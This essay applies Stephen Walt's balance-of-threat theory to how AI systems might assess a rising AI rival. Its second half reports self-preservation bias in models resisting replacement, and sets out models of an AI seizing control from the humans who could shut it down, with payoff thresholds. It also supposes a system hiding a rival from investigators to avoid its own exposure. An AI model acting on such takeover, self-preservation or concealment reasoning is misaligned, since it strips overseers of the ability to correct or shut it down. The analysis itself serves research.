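# How AI Systems Might Judge a Rising AI Rival: Walt's Four Sources of Threat

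## Why states ally against threats and not simply against power

Balance-of-threat theory is an account of how states choose their allies. Stephen Walt, an American political scientist, proposed it in a 1985 article, "Alliance Formation and the Balance of World Power", and developed it in a 1987 book, *The Origins of Alliances*. Its central claim is that states ally against whichever state threatens them most, which need not be the strongest. Walt traced the level of threat to four things: a state's total power, its nearness, its capacity to attack, and what others believe it intends. He meant to correct an older theory, balance-of-power theory, in which power alone decides who allies against whom.

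Walt wrote about governments and armies. Companies now run many AI systems side by side, and one of them might gain power over the rest or try to seize it. This raises the similar question of whether the other systems would treat it as a threat, and on what grounds. No published study appears to have tested Walt's four factors on AI systems, so applying them to AI is reasoning by analogy. The analogy can be no better than the original theory, which is supported by evidence but has some weaknesses.

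### Anarchy, balancing and bandwagoning

Scholars of international relations use "anarchy" to mean the absence of any authority above states, not chaos. India and Pakistan each have a government, but no government sits over both. If one breaks a treaty or sends its army across the border, the other has no police force to call. States therefore have to provide for their own safety, with their own arms or with the help of allies. They also have to worry about neighbours who are peaceful today, because nobody can guarantee what those neighbours will want in ten years.

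Kenneth Waltz gave this reasoning its best-known modern form, known as structural realism or neorealism. Many people had doubted that a theory of international politics was possible. In *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*, Waltz (1988) recalls that Hans Morgenthau, the leading realist of the previous generation, liked to quote Pascal's remark that history would have gone differently if Cleopatra's nose had been shorter, and then ask how anyone could systematise that. Waltz's answer, in effect, was to set aside personalities, ideologies and forms of government, and ask what states would tend to do given only anarchy and the way capabilities are spread among them.

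Suppose a region has three states. The strongest has 50 units of military strength, the next has 30 and the smallest has 20. The smallest can side with the strongest, which scholars call bandwagoning. The pair then has 70 units against 30, and once they have beaten the middle state, nothing protects the small partner from the large one. Or the smallest can side with the middle state, which is balancing. Now the two sides stand at 50 each, and the middle state cannot afford to lose its partner. (A state can also balance without allies by building up its own forces. Defense Priorities' *Grand strategy: The balance of power*, an explainer from an American think tank, covers this under the usual name, internal balancing.)

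Waltz thought the small state would balance. "Secondary states, if they are free to choose, flock to the weaker side", he wrote in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), in a passage Walt (1988) quotes in full in *Testing theories of alliance formation*. Waltz reasoned that the stronger side is the one that threatens them and that the weaker side will value them more. Later summaries tend to drop his proviso that the weaker side is safer only if the coalition becomes strong enough to hold off an attack. If the three states had 50, 10 and 5 units instead of 50, 30 and 20, the two weaker states would have only 15 units against 50, and the argument for balancing would fail.

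Politicians have often believed the opposite. Ronald Reagan, asking Congress in 1983 to support the contra rebels in Nicaragua, warned that if the United States could not prevail in Central America, its alliances elsewhere would crumble. That makes sense only if allies tend to join whoever seems to be winning. *Bandwagoning for Profit* (Schweller, 1994) describes the two worldviews behind this disagreement. If states bandwagon, regions are so closely connected that a small local defeat can set off a cascade. If they balance, each region more or less corrects itself, and a great power can limit its commitments to the places that matter to it. Walt adds that in a world of bandwagoning, empires would be easy to build, since every conquest brings in new followers, but also fragile, since a minor setback could make those followers desert. He argues in his book that Napoleon and Hitler both underestimated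 the losses their wars would bring because they wrongly expected their opponents to give in.

### Four sources of threat

Walt agreed with Waltz that states usually balance but disagreed about what they balance against, so he redefined balancing and bandwagoning. In his usage, a state balances when it allies with others against the main source of danger and bandwagons when it allies with that source. Power is one of four parts of the danger, and Walt qualifies his claim about each part with "all else being equal."

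**Aggregate power** is the sum of a state's resources, including its population, industry, armed forces and technology. The more a state has, the more harm it could do. George Kennan and Walter Lippmann reasoned this way in the early Cold War when they argued that the United States should keep any single state from controlling the industrial centres of Europe and Asia together. They thought a state with that much industry would be dangerous to America almost regardless of which state it was. But Walt points out that a strong state can reward its friends as well as punish its enemies, so its power alone does not determine whether others will resist it or join it.

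**Proximity** matters because states find it harder to project force over long distances. Walt gives the example of German officials who complained before the First World War that the British press made a fuss about Germany's new warships and ignored similar building in countries such as Brazil. The British replied that Germany's coast was much closer. Walt also cites the *Arthashastra*, an ancient Indian treatise on statecraft, which advises a king to regard his neighbours as enemies and his neighbours' neighbours as friends. Alliances on that pattern look like a chequerboard. Pakistan's long friendship with China fits the pattern well, since India borders both.

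**Offensive capability** is the ability to threaten another state's territory or independence without suffering unacceptable losses. It differs from aggregate power because states with similar resources can differ in their ability to attack. A poorer country with fast armoured divisions may frighten its neighbours more than a rich one with fortresses and a militia. Admiral Tirpitz, who built the German battle fleet before 1914, hoped it would deter Britain from opposing Germany. The British saw the fleet as a threat, so they built more ships and moved closer to France and Russia. Walt treats proximity as a separate factor. Being close makes an attack easier, but it also gives states more to quarrel about, such as where a border runs.

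The last factor, **perceived intentions**, is what other governments believe a state wants to do with its strength. Walt's example is Libya under Muammar Qaddafi. Libya had a small population and an unimpressive army, but its neighbours and several distant powers worked together against it because they thought Qaddafi was aggressive. Britain before 1914 is a larger example. Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, wrote afterwards that Britain had no objection in principle to one group of powers being predominant in Europe, as long as that group made for stability and peace. Britain moved to the other side when the predominant power turned aggressive.

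Intentions also affect which response makes sense. If a small state thinks a large neighbour has limited demands, it may be able to stay safe by going along with them. If it thinks the neighbour will eventually take it over whatever it does, it gains nothing by joining the neighbour, and resisting is the better choice even if it is unlikely to succeed.

Walt refers to "perceived" intentions because governments can mistake hostile states for friendly ones, or the reverse, for years at a time. He says the slow response to Nazi Germany ended once events had made Hitler's ultimate aims clear. Jawaharlal Nehru, India's first prime minister, made a comparable mistake about China. He saw it as a fellow Asian country that had just thrown off foreign interference and expected conciliation to keep relations good, but the border war of 1962 proved him wrong.

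### When states join the side that threatens them

Walt expected bandwagoning to be rare, and he tried to say when it would happen.

Weak states are the most likely to accommodate a threatening power instead of allying against it. A great power can alter the outcome of a war by changing sides, but a very small state adds almost nothing to a defensive coalition and may suffer terribly for joining it, so it has more reason to come to terms with the strongest state nearby. This is especially true of small countries that border a great power. Finland after 1945 is the standard example. It kept its own institutions and deferred to the Soviet Union in foreign policy. Its long-serving president, Urho Kekkonen, argued that an alliance with a rival great power would oblige Finland to guard the Russian border and make it the first country to be overrun, with no say over whether there was a war.

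A state may also have no allies available. To balance against a threat, it needs partners who will keep their promises and arrive in time. King Leopold of Belgium defended his country's neutrality between the world wars by arguing that even a loyal ally would arrive only after the invader had struck and done the damage. A state that expects to fight alone may accommodate the threat instead.

The last condition is timing. In peacetime, or early in a war, nobody knows who will win and most states balance. Once the result is nearly certain, the losing side's partners start trying to leave the alliance, and neutral states side with the likely winner. Romania and Bulgaria fought alongside Nazi Germany but switched to the Allies as the Red Army approached in 1944. After the war, states return to balancing, because the defeated state is no longer a threat and the victors begin to worry about one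 another.

States also choose sides for gain, as Walt himself noted. Mussolini brought Italy into the war against France in June 1940, when France was already collapsing, because he wanted a share of the spoils. Schweller argued from cases like this that Walt had looked for bandwagoning only among states under threat, and so had missed the many states that join the stronger side because they expect to profit. The criticism is fair, because a theory of how states respond to danger explains little about states that see an opportunity.

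### What Walt offered as evidence

The clearest evidence is a set of figures in the notes to Walt's 1988 article, which show that the two sides in the great conflicts of the twentieth century were unevenly matched. If states allied simply against power, the sides should have been roughly even, because uncommitted states would have kept joining the weaker one.

| Conflict | Side that formed against the threat | Side seen as the threat |
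|---|---|---|
| First World War, share of world industrial production | Britain, France and Russia: 27.9% | Germany and Austria-Hungary: 19.2% |
| Cold War in 1950, share of gross world product | United States: about 40% | Soviet Union: 13.5% |

When Russia left the First World War and the United States entered, the Allies' share of world industry rose to 51.7%. In the Second World War, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union together outspent Germany on defence by roughly 4.5 to 1. Walt's explanation for these imbalances is that Germany, though weaker overall, was more dangerous because it behaved more aggressively.

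The 1914 figures are less decisive than they look because they compare coalitions, while Waltz's claim starts from individual states. Germany had the largest industrial economy in Europe in 1914, so a defender of Waltz can say that Britain, France and Russia did ally against the strongest state within reach, and that a successful balancing coalition naturally ends up bigger than its target. The United States is harder to explain this way. It had the world's largest economy, but the other powers welcomed it instead of combining against it.

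In 1950 the United States was indisputably the strongest single state, with about three times the Soviet Union's output, far superior naval and air forces, and a clear lead in deliverable atomic weapons. Britain, France and Italy had still signed a treaty with Washington, though balancing against power alone would have meant leaning towards Moscow. Walt's four factors predict this choice because the Soviet army was in the middle of Germany, the United States was across an ocean, and West European governments feared Stalin's intentions much more than Truman's.

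The imbalance did not even out with time. In the 1980s, by Walt's count, the United States and its allies still led the Soviet bloc by more than 3 to 1 in national product and nearly 2 to 1 in population, and China's move towards the West had widened the gap. But the two blocs had about the same number of men under arms, and the West spent only about 15% more on defence. Someone who measures power in soldiers rather than output could therefore argue that the blocs were balanced.

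Such totals cannot explain why a government chose as it did, so Walt turned to diplomatic history. His book covers alliances in the Middle East from 1955 to 1979, from the Baghdad Pact (a treaty linking Britain with Turkey, Iraq, Iran and Pakistan) to the Camp David accords between Egypt and Israel. He found that balancing was far more common than bandwagoning, and that states in the region mostly allied against one another. They were more concerned about their neighbors than about the contest between the superpowers, even though the superpowers were far more powerful.

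The 1988 article adds Iran, Turkey, India and Pakistan. India's case clearly separates power from threat. After China defeated it in 1962, India took $92 million worth of arms from the United States by 1965 and $130 million worth from the Soviet Union by May 1964. China was weaker than either superpower, but it had just invaded India, so India accepted help against it from both.

Iran in 1946 is a more awkward but more instructive case. Soviet troops had stayed in the north after British and American forces left the country, and two breakaway republics had appeared there, in Azerbaijan and the Kurdish region. The prime minister, Ahmad Qavam, began by conciliating Moscow. He negotiated an oil agreement and in August brought three members of the communist Tudeh party into his cabinet. He also repeatedly asked the American ambassador what help he could count on, and was mostly told that Iran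 should rely on the United Nations. Even so, in October he dismissed the Tudeh ministers on the Shah's orders, and then prepared to send troops into Azerbaijan.

Walt takes this as evidence that the urge to balance is strong, and he is right to. But it fits poorly with his own list of conditions. Iran was weak, bordered a great power and had no firm promise from any ally, so it was a very strong candidate for bandwagoning. Several historians attribute the outcome to private encouragement from the American ambassador, George Allen, in October. Walt replies that Qavam had begun to think about changing policy in September. Under either explanation, the conditions indicate where bandwagoning is more likely but do not predict it in each case.

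The end of the Cold War supplied a test that nobody had planned. Ikenberry (2002), in *America Unrivaled*, sets out the puzzle. Between 1990 and 1998 the American economy grew by 27%, against 15% for the European Union and 9% for Japan, and the United States came to account for roughly 80% of the world's military research and development. Habsburg Spain, Napoleonic France and Nazi Germany had all provoked great coalitions against themselves. The United States provoked grumbling. Waltz (2000), in *Structural Realism after the Cold War*, held that a new balance would form eventually and that theory could not say when. Walt's answer was that most of the other powers did not see the United States as much of a threat, for all its strength. Walt (2009), in *Alliances in a unipolar World*, went further and named a condition: outright balancing would stay unlikely unless the dominant state began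 a major effort to expand. That is the more useful forecast, because an observer can tell when the condition has been met. Waltz's forecast has no date on it, and so no year of quiet can count against it. (Historians who have looked across many centuries have since questioned how regular balancing is in the first place, which is trouble for both men.)

### Missing weights, and a theory that may explain too much

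Walt describes threat as a function of four sources but doesn't say how to weight them. He concedes in his book that nobody can tell in advance which source will matter most in a given case, only that all of them are likely to play some part. This is a problem only when the sources point in different directions, which they did not for Western Europe in 1950. For example, the theory gives no way to determine whether a small, hostile state next door is a greater threat than a huge, friendly one overseas.

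Walt grants in the 1988 article that the balance of threats would be difficult to measure, but he replies that the balance of power is too. He also shows that the theory can make some predictions without weighting its four factors. For example, if two states are equally powerful and one seems more aggressive, others are more likely to align against that one. Power is indeed hard to measure, as the earlier comparison of counting soldiers with counting output showed. But someone who uses power alone has to decide only how to measure one quantity, while Walt has to measure four and decide how much weight to give each. Without weights, he can only compare cases in which three factors are the same and the fourth differs, and such cases are rare in history.

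John Vasquez, another American political scientist, made a more damaging charge in the *American Political Science Review* in 1997. He applied a standard from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos, who held that researchers nearly always respond to a failed prediction by adjusting less central parts of the theory. Lakatos thought this was healthy if the adjusted theory went on to predict new facts. If the adjustments only accommodated failures, the line of research was degenerating, and Vasquez thought this was true of realism. Waltz had said that states balance against power. Walt found that they often did not, and presented this as a refinement of realism when he could have called it a refutation. Schweller then found states joining the stronger side for profit, and realists treated that as a realist finding too. Vasquez asked what behavior realists would accept as evidence against their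 theory, since they could claim support from states that balanced against power, balanced against something else, or did not balance at all.

Walt replied in the same journal with "The Progressive Power of Realism". He argued that failing Lakatos's criteria mattered little because philosophers and historians of science had largely abandoned them. He also described realism as a family of competing theories rather than a single theory with a single prediction, so he saw contradictions between realists as a normal part of research, not a sign of decay. Finally, he thought Vasquez had overlooked much of the work in which realists had made progress.

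The point about competing theories seems right to a degree. Balance-of-threat theory can be tested, since it would count against the theory if states regularly allied against a distant, defensive and well-liked great power while ignoring an armed and hostile neighbour. The theory also explains the lopsided coalitions that Waltz's version does not, which justifies some of its extra complexity. But Vasquez's argument does weaken the claim of realism as a whole to credit for Walt's success. Legro and Moravcsik (1999) make a related criticism in *Is Anybody Still a Realist?*. They accept that research advances by refining earlier theories to deal with anomalies, but they object that recent realists, including Walt, get their results from beliefs and preferences, which other schools of thought have always stressed and realism had set out to do without.

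Walt's theory is most in danger of explaining too much when it appeals to perceived intentions, as revolutionary Iran shows. After 1979 Ayatollah Khomeini denounced both the United States and the Soviet Union as Satans, and his government declined to rely on the distant United States against the Soviet Union on its border. Walt wrote that this did not by itself refute his theory, since ideology naturally weighs heavily with a revolutionary regime. He expected Soviet proximity to push Iran back towards at least amicable relations with Washington as the fervour faded, but the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, before that prediction could be tested. One could equally count the case as a success for the theory by saying that Khomeini saw hostile intentions in Washington and balanced against them. An analyst who infers what a government feared from the allies it chose will never find an exception.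 To test the theory, the analyst has to establish the government's beliefs from evidence that predates the alliance, such as cabinet papers, intelligence assessments or its officials' questions to foreign ambassadors.

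## When an AI system can judge another as a threat

Walt could assume that a state expects to exist next year, that it has land and people an invader could take, that it has at least a few soldiers, and that no court will stop an invasion. An AI system may meet none of these conditions. For example, a language model that translates one contract and then stops running has nothing that another system's rise could put at risk.

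Some terms will help here. The judging system is the AI system that assesses another as a possible threat. The rising rival is the system it assesses, whose power is growing relative to the others. A power bid is an attempt by an AI system to gain control that others could not afterwards reverse. Walt's theory can apply only if the judging system has goals that outlast its current task and the rival's success would affect them. The judging system also needs some means of responding, and there must be no higher authority that reliably settles the matter. ("Goal" describes behaviour here. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, use the word in the same way, for systems that act as if they were pursuing something, whether or not they are conscious.)

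### Goals that reach past the task

In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Saklakov (2026) models when an AI system would gain by seizing control from the humans who can switch it off, and the answer depends heavily on the system's patience. The system receives one unit of reward at each time step. At each step the humans shut it down with probability p, after which it receives nothing. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 represents its patience, so a reward one step away counts γ times as much as a reward now. If the system instead takes over at once, it loses C units and the current step's reward, but then runs forever with no risk of shutdown.

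Carrying on is worth 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)), and taking over is worth γ/(1 − γ) − C. Taking over therefore pays whenever C is below a threshold:

C* = γ/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − p))

With γ at 0.99 and a 1% risk of shutdown per step, the threshold is 48.75, so the system would sacrifice almost 49 steps' worth of reward to be safe. With γ at 0.9 and a 10% risk, it would sacrifice fewer than four. With γ at 0.5, the threshold is negative even when the risk is 50%, so the system would not take over even if it had to sacrifice nothing. The model counts safety from shutdown as the only benefit of taking over, so if p is zero, the threshold is −1 whatever the value of γ. A real rival might also take control to gain computing power or money.

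The same discounting applies to the judging system. Suppose it would lose one unit per step if a rival won, starting a hundred steps from now. That is equivalent to losing about 37 units today if γ is 0.99, but less than a thousandth of a unit if γ is 0.9, which would give the system almost no reason to care.

It is uncertain whether today's models have such goals. Arbel and colleagues argue that training on long problems with checkable answers seems to make models both able and inclined to pursue objectives. They also say a system's goals come from a mixture of its training, instructions, stored memories and the user's request. Some of these disappear when a conversation ends, but whatever training has put into the weights (the numbers that define the model) remains in the next one. A copy that runs for ten minutes could in principle have a goal about something ten years away, just as people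 care about grandchildren they will never meet.

### A stake in the result, and some way to affect it

Lasting goals don't give a system reason to see a rival as a threat if the rival's success wouldn't affect those goals. A system whose only aim is to keep a museum's humidity at 50% may not be threatened by a system that takes over the bond market. But most ambitious goals require computing power, money and influence, which other systems want too. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, wrote that AI systems seeking power against their designers' wishes would be competing for it with humans "(and with each other)". He made the point almost in passing, since his concern was that humans would lose power, whether to one system or to many. He also acknowledged that such systems might cooperate.

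Wu's student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022), extends this idea. It suggests that an AI system might stop another from exterminating humanity because the other system would benefit more from the extermination. This is speculation, but it identifies a second way to have a stake. A system that doesn't value the thing under attack still has a stake in it if its loss would make a rival stronger.

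The judging system must also be able to act, since an opinion it can't act on would have no effect on events. The action can be small. A coding assistant, for example, could refuse to approve a rival's software changes or alert an engineer. Wu argues that blocking a bid for domination usually takes less than carrying one out.

Saklakov's model assumes that a takeover always succeeds, so it leaves out resistance. If a failed attempt instead ends in shutdown, with γ still at 0.99 and the shutdown risk still at 1%, carrying on is worth 50.25 units and a successful takeover is worth 99 before costs. Even a takeover with no costs would then need to succeed about 51% of the time to be worth trying. If other systems could push the odds below that, the AI would have no motive to attempt one.

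Saklakov conjectures that a single system with something to gain from seizing power could destabilise a world of many AI systems. He offers no proof, and the calculation above suggests that the others might instead deter it. The outcome would depend on whether the other systems could recognise the danger and act together in time, as it does for states.

### Owners, courts and anarchy

The absence of a higher authority is the hardest condition to assume. If a scheduling system starts taking over servers that a billing system needs, an engineer can revoke the scheduling system's permission, so the billing system doesn't have to look for allies. Carlsmith calls this kind of intervention correction. His easy case is a laboratory that notices an AI system trying to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts the system down. He expects serious failures to bring product recalls, new laws and perhaps international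 agreements. While these controls work, a contest between two AI systems is closer to a dispute between departments of a firm than to the rivalries between states that Walt studied.

It can fail in several ways, each of which would bring the situation closer to anarchy. Owners may not notice the problem. Arbel and colleagues point out that checking every decision an AI agent makes would cost more than the agent saves, and Carlsmith adds that a capable system could behave well for years, until an open move was worth the risk. Owners may notice but be unable to act, for instance because the system has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers. Or they may decide that the fix is too disruptive, since removing every copy might mean shutting down the internet. Carlsmith considers cases in which humans end up sharing power with systems they cannot correct, but he doubts that such an arrangement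 would last.

AI systems can also be in anarchy because their owners are. Two systems working for competing firms in France are both under the authority of French courts. But India and Pakistan have no common government above them, so AI systems working for their armed forces would be in anarchy even if each obeyed its owner perfectly. Anarchy among AI systems would therefore probably arrive in some places long before others, and military systems are an obvious place to expect it early.

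Unlike a state, an AI system has overseers, and it may fear them. In Saklakov's model, humans are the only danger to the system. He also argues that no stable peace is possible if a system would lose nothing by seizing control and both sides know this, because the humans will shut it down before it can act. If a judging system takes the humans' place, this becomes a rough argument for attacking a rival early. But the argument requires each side to know the other's incentives, and Saklakov warns that working these out may be computationally intractable. A judging system with something to hide might also not report a rival, because an investigation could expose both.

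### Which thing is the actor?

The boundary between one AI system and another is much less clear than the boundary between France and a rival state. Arbel and colleagues imagine a household in 2030 that asks an AI agent to speed up its internet connection. The agent creates seventeen copies of itself and brings in models from other companies, and three months later the FBI comes to the door because somebody's agent has used a defence contractor's network. It is hard even to say how many actors were involved. Philosophers have proposed several answers to what counts as one, and *Where is the Mind?* (2026) mentions the model as a whole, a physical machine running it, and the model as it takes part in a single conversation.

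The choice determines which systems can be rivals. Suppose a shipping company runs many copies of a model called X and assigns a team of them to plan routes. One copy on that team is judging three other systems that are gaining power: another copy of X on the team, a copy of X at a competing company, and a different model, Y, which handles the first company's accounts.

| What counts as the actor | Copy of X on the same team | Copy of X at the competitor | Model Y at the same company |
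|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | Same actor | Same actor | Possible rival |
| One running copy | Possible rival | Possible rival | Possible rival |
| The team of copies | Same actor | Possible rival | Possible rival |
| The company with its models | Same actor | Possible rival | Same actor |

Arbel and colleagues would count whatever holds a coherent set of goals as a single agent. In their example, nobody can tell the identical twins Anna and Betty apart, so Anna always gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will never restrain Betty, and they are two agents. But if each twin is content as long as either of them gets what she wants, the law has to treat them as one.

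That seems the right test for judging threats too. The actor is all the running copies that pursue the same goals and can act together. Copies with identical weights are more likely to share goals, but they may still differ if they have opposing instructions. A company is part of the actor as long as its systems do what it wants. Once they stop, the company is better seen as a backer, which supplies resources and may withdraw them.

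Developers can also influence where a model draws the line between itself and others. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, trained versions of five open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) to identify "I" with the weights, the running process, the model family, the goal or the preferences. The 1,200 training dialogues for each identity contained no wishes or intentions. Before this training, the models described an identical copy as themselves in fewer than 1% of answers. Afterward, the figure was 70% for versions trained to identify with their weights, 80% for those trained to identify with a goal and 0% for those trained to identify with the running process. These results suggest that a fairly small amount of training may change which systems a model sees as being on its side, although answers to short written scenarios don't show what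 a model would do with real power.

### Valuing survival and valuing outcomes

Replacement in itself threatens only a system that values its own survival. A system that values an outcome in the world, such as curing malaria, loses nothing if its successor pursues the cure equally well. It has a practical reason to stay on, since it can't work on malaria once it is switched off, but that reason disappears when an equally good system takes over. Some goals fall between these two kinds. Arbel and colleagues give the example of wanting to climb Kilimanjaro, a desire that a friend's climb does not satisfy. A model trained to be helpful might likewise want to do the helping itself, in which case even an excellent replacement would be a loss.

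Hao and Ho came close to testing this. They told models that a maintainer planned to shut them down, delete their parameters and give their work to a substitute. The versions that identified with their weights approved in 74% of cases when the substitute was identical and 18% when it was an unrelated model. For the versions that identified with a goal, the figures were 95% and 52%. The untrained models approved of the identical substitute 47% of the time and the unrelated one 58%. The comparison is imperfect because the unrelated substitute had a different goal and the scenario did not specify whether any other system would pursue the original one.

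*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini et al., 2026) gave 23 ordinary models the same figures twice, once in the role of a deployed system facing replacement and once as the proposed successor. It measured how often each model argued for keeping the old system in the first role but for replacing it in the second. Thirteen models did this in more than 40% of scenarios. The paper varied the wording for only one model, Qwen3-30B. Describing the successor as a fine-tuned version of the old system lowered that model's rate from 76.6% to 67.9%, while mentioning a competitor raised it to 81.4%.

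Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate, 3.5%. In a separate test with real product names, it also accepted replacement by models with lower benchmark scores. A system that cared about outcomes should have objected to those replacements, so the low rate may reflect deference, a third possibility, rather than a concern for outcomes alone. A system that defers to any successor would judge threats poorly because it would recognize so few of them.

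### Threat as an expected loss

Walt never combined his four sources into a single measure. For AI systems one can treat threat as an expected loss. This formula is a reconstruction, and neither Walt nor the writers on AI discussed here proposed it:

threat = b × s × (q − v)

Here b is the chance that the rival makes a power bid, and s is the chance that a bid lets the rival get its way on what the judging system cares about. The other two terms, q and v, measure how much of what the judging system values comes about, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The baseline value, q, is what the judging system expects if no power bid happens, and v is what it expects if the rival wins.

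If the rival makes no bid, or makes one and fails, the judging system still expects q. If the rival succeeds, which has probability b × s, the judging system gets v. The probability-weighted average of these outcomes is q − b × s × (q − v), and the amount subtracted is the threat. This assumes that a failed bid does no damage, which would be false if the two sides wrecked each other's data centres.

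Suppose b is 10%, s is 50% and q is 0.8, and the winner would shut the judging system down and do its work equally well. For a system that values only its own survival, v is 0 and the threat is 0.04. For a system that values only the work, v is still 0.8 and the threat is zero. (If v were higher than q, the result would be negative and the rival's victory would be a gain.)

Of Walt's factors, aggregate power, proximity and offensive capability mostly raise s. They can also raise b, since a rival that expects an easy victory has more reason to try, and Walt thought neighbours have more to quarrel about. Perceived intentions determine b and v, because they concern whether the rival would make a bid and what it would do after winning. Effective human oversight lowers s, and it may lower b if the rival expects to be caught.

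Because the terms are multiplied, a rival that will never make a bid poses no threat, however strong it is. Walt's list leaves this open, and a score that added the four factors would still rate a strong rival as dangerous. Multiplying fits Western Europe's relaxed view of American power in 1950. It also makes the result very sensitive to b, which is probably the hardest term for a judging system to estimate.

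## Aggregate power: compute, copies and backers

Aggregate power mainly affects s, the chance in the formula that a power bid succeeds. Walt measured a state's aggregate power by its population, industry, armed forces and technology. An AI system has no population or industry of its own, so an AI system judging a rival would need a different list. The list here, like the formula, is a reconstruction.

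Compute, the processing power of the chips a system can run on, is the closest equivalent to industry in Walt's account, because everything else the system does depends on it. Running copies are the closest equivalent to population. If a rival has 100,000 chips and each copy needs eight, it can run 12,500 copies at once, or fewer at higher speed. Ten ordinary copies and one copy running ten times as fast take the same time to read ten contracts. But only the fast copy will finish a long proof sooner, because each step of a proof depends on the one before. Money buys more compute and pays people. Algorithmic knowledge, meaning the techniques that get more out of the same chips, corresponds to Walt's technology.

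Backers are the people and institutions willing to act for the system, such as an engineer who restores its access after a shutdown. Some may have little choice about backing it. On her blog Planned Obsolescence, AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra describes a future in which the police and the army depend on one company's AI for protection against everyone else's. Officials in that position could hardly switch the system off, whatever they thought of it.

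### Resources on loan

Nearly everything on this list belongs to somebody other than the AI system. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, lists the owner and the user of each large data centre separately, and they are often different companies. Amazon owns the New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses. Anthropic also uses Colossus 1, which is owned by SpaceXAI, a competitor. A Claude model running at Colossus 1 could therefore lose its hardware if Anthropic switched it off or if SpaceXAI ended the arrangement.

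States also have resources that are borrowed or that others can cut off. In 2022, for example, Western governments froze roughly half of the Russian central bank's foreign reserves. But a state normally controls most of its own army and industry, while an AI system's owner may be able to take back almost everything the system controls.

Suppose a rival controls 10 units of resources outright, for instance on machines its owner doesn't know about, and its owner lends it another 90. If there is a 90% chance that the owner would withdraw the 90 units during a power bid, the rival's expected resources are 10 + 0.1 × 90 = 19 units, though it would actually have either 100 or 10. A judging system that counted only the total would greatly overrate a rival with a watchful owner, but it would be about right if the owner supported the bid or failed to notice it.

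### Why a correct estimate soon expires

A state needs about eighteen years to raise a soldier, but an AI system can add copies of itself in hours if it has spare chips or takes them from other work. New hardware arrives more slowly, though still fast by the standards of heavy industry. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years.

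Because of this speed, growth rates matter more than they do between states. Suppose the judging system has 100 units of resources, which double every seven months, and the rival has 50, which double every four. (Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity of the world's largest data centre has doubled about every seven months since August 2024. The four-month figure is invented.) The rival catches up after a little over nine months. After two years it has 3,200 units and the judging system has 1,077. A count of the rival's resources that was accurate three months ago would now be about 40% too low.

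The balance of power between states shifts far more slowly than in the AI example, where the rival's relative size doubles about every nine months. At the growth rates Ikenberry gives for the 1990s, the American economy would take about 56 years to double relative to the European Union's.

Growth rates are also hard to estimate precisely. If the rival's resources really double every five months instead of four, it needs seventeen and a half months to catch up, nearly twice as long. A one-month error in the doubling time is easy to make. When Epoch AI allowed for noise in its own data, its estimate of the largest data centre's growth ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold a year, or a doubling time of between five and ten months.

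A lead can widen even if both systems follow the same path. Cotra points out that once AI speeds up AI research, the same gap in months becomes a much larger gap in capability. If capability doubles once a year, a system three months ahead is about 19% more capable than its follower. If capability doubles every month, a three-month lead makes it eight times as capable.

Something like this may have begun. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks investigating research at Anthropic. It estimated that scores for the company's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. At that pace, a competitor three months behind has as much ground to make up as one almost six months behind did before.

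The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model when a lead becomes decisive by converting compute, resources and intelligence into time. In their simplest model, the first system wins outright if it can prepare an attack before the second can catch up and prepare a defence. If an attack takes 30 days to prepare and a defence takes 10, the second system is safe only if it is less than 20 days behind. If faster research halves both preparation times, it must be less than 10 days behind. The model assumes that the leader attacks as soon as it can, so it describes what a lead makes possible but not whether a given rival would use it.

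Estimates by people who follow AI closely also go out of date. In January 2026, Cotra forecast METR's "time horizon" for the end of the year. The time horizon is the length of task that a model completes about half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. The best model's time horizon was then about five hours, and her median forecast was 24 hours. In early March, Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached an estimated 12 hours and that her forecast looked much too low. The new estimate was itself uncertain, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

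### Counting chips from outside

Governments have tried to measure one another's power for centuries, and Defense Priorities calls every such assessment an approximation. One widely used index combines military spending, military personnel, energy consumption, iron and steel production, urban population and total population, but a state can score well on all six and still fight badly. Governments also get simple counts wrong. In the late 1950s, American officials feared that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, until satellite photographs in 1961 showed that it had only a few.

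Epoch's researchers find large AI data centres through company announcements, permits and news reports, then study satellite images of each site. If they know which chips a site holds and how many, they estimate its power by multiplying the number of chips by the server power per chip. Otherwise they often infer the power from the visible cooling equipment, which is less reliable. An AI system judging a rival could make the same estimates if it had access to the same images and permits.

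Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives these estimates for November. Such estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, and the last column applies that factor.

| Site | Owner | Users | Estimated power for computing | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 741–1,452 MW |
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 946 MW | 676–1,324 MW |
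| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 MW | 589–1,154 MW |

The ranges overlap so much that the order is uncertain. It also depends on whether capacity is measured in electricity or computing power, since some chips do more with the same electricity. In Epoch's series on computing capacity, Colossus 2 leads, with the equivalent of about 1.1 million Nvidia H100 chips projected for July 2026 against 820,000 at New Carlisle in June. Still, an error of a factor of 1.4 is small compared with the growth rates, amounting to less than four months of growth at a doubling time of seven months.

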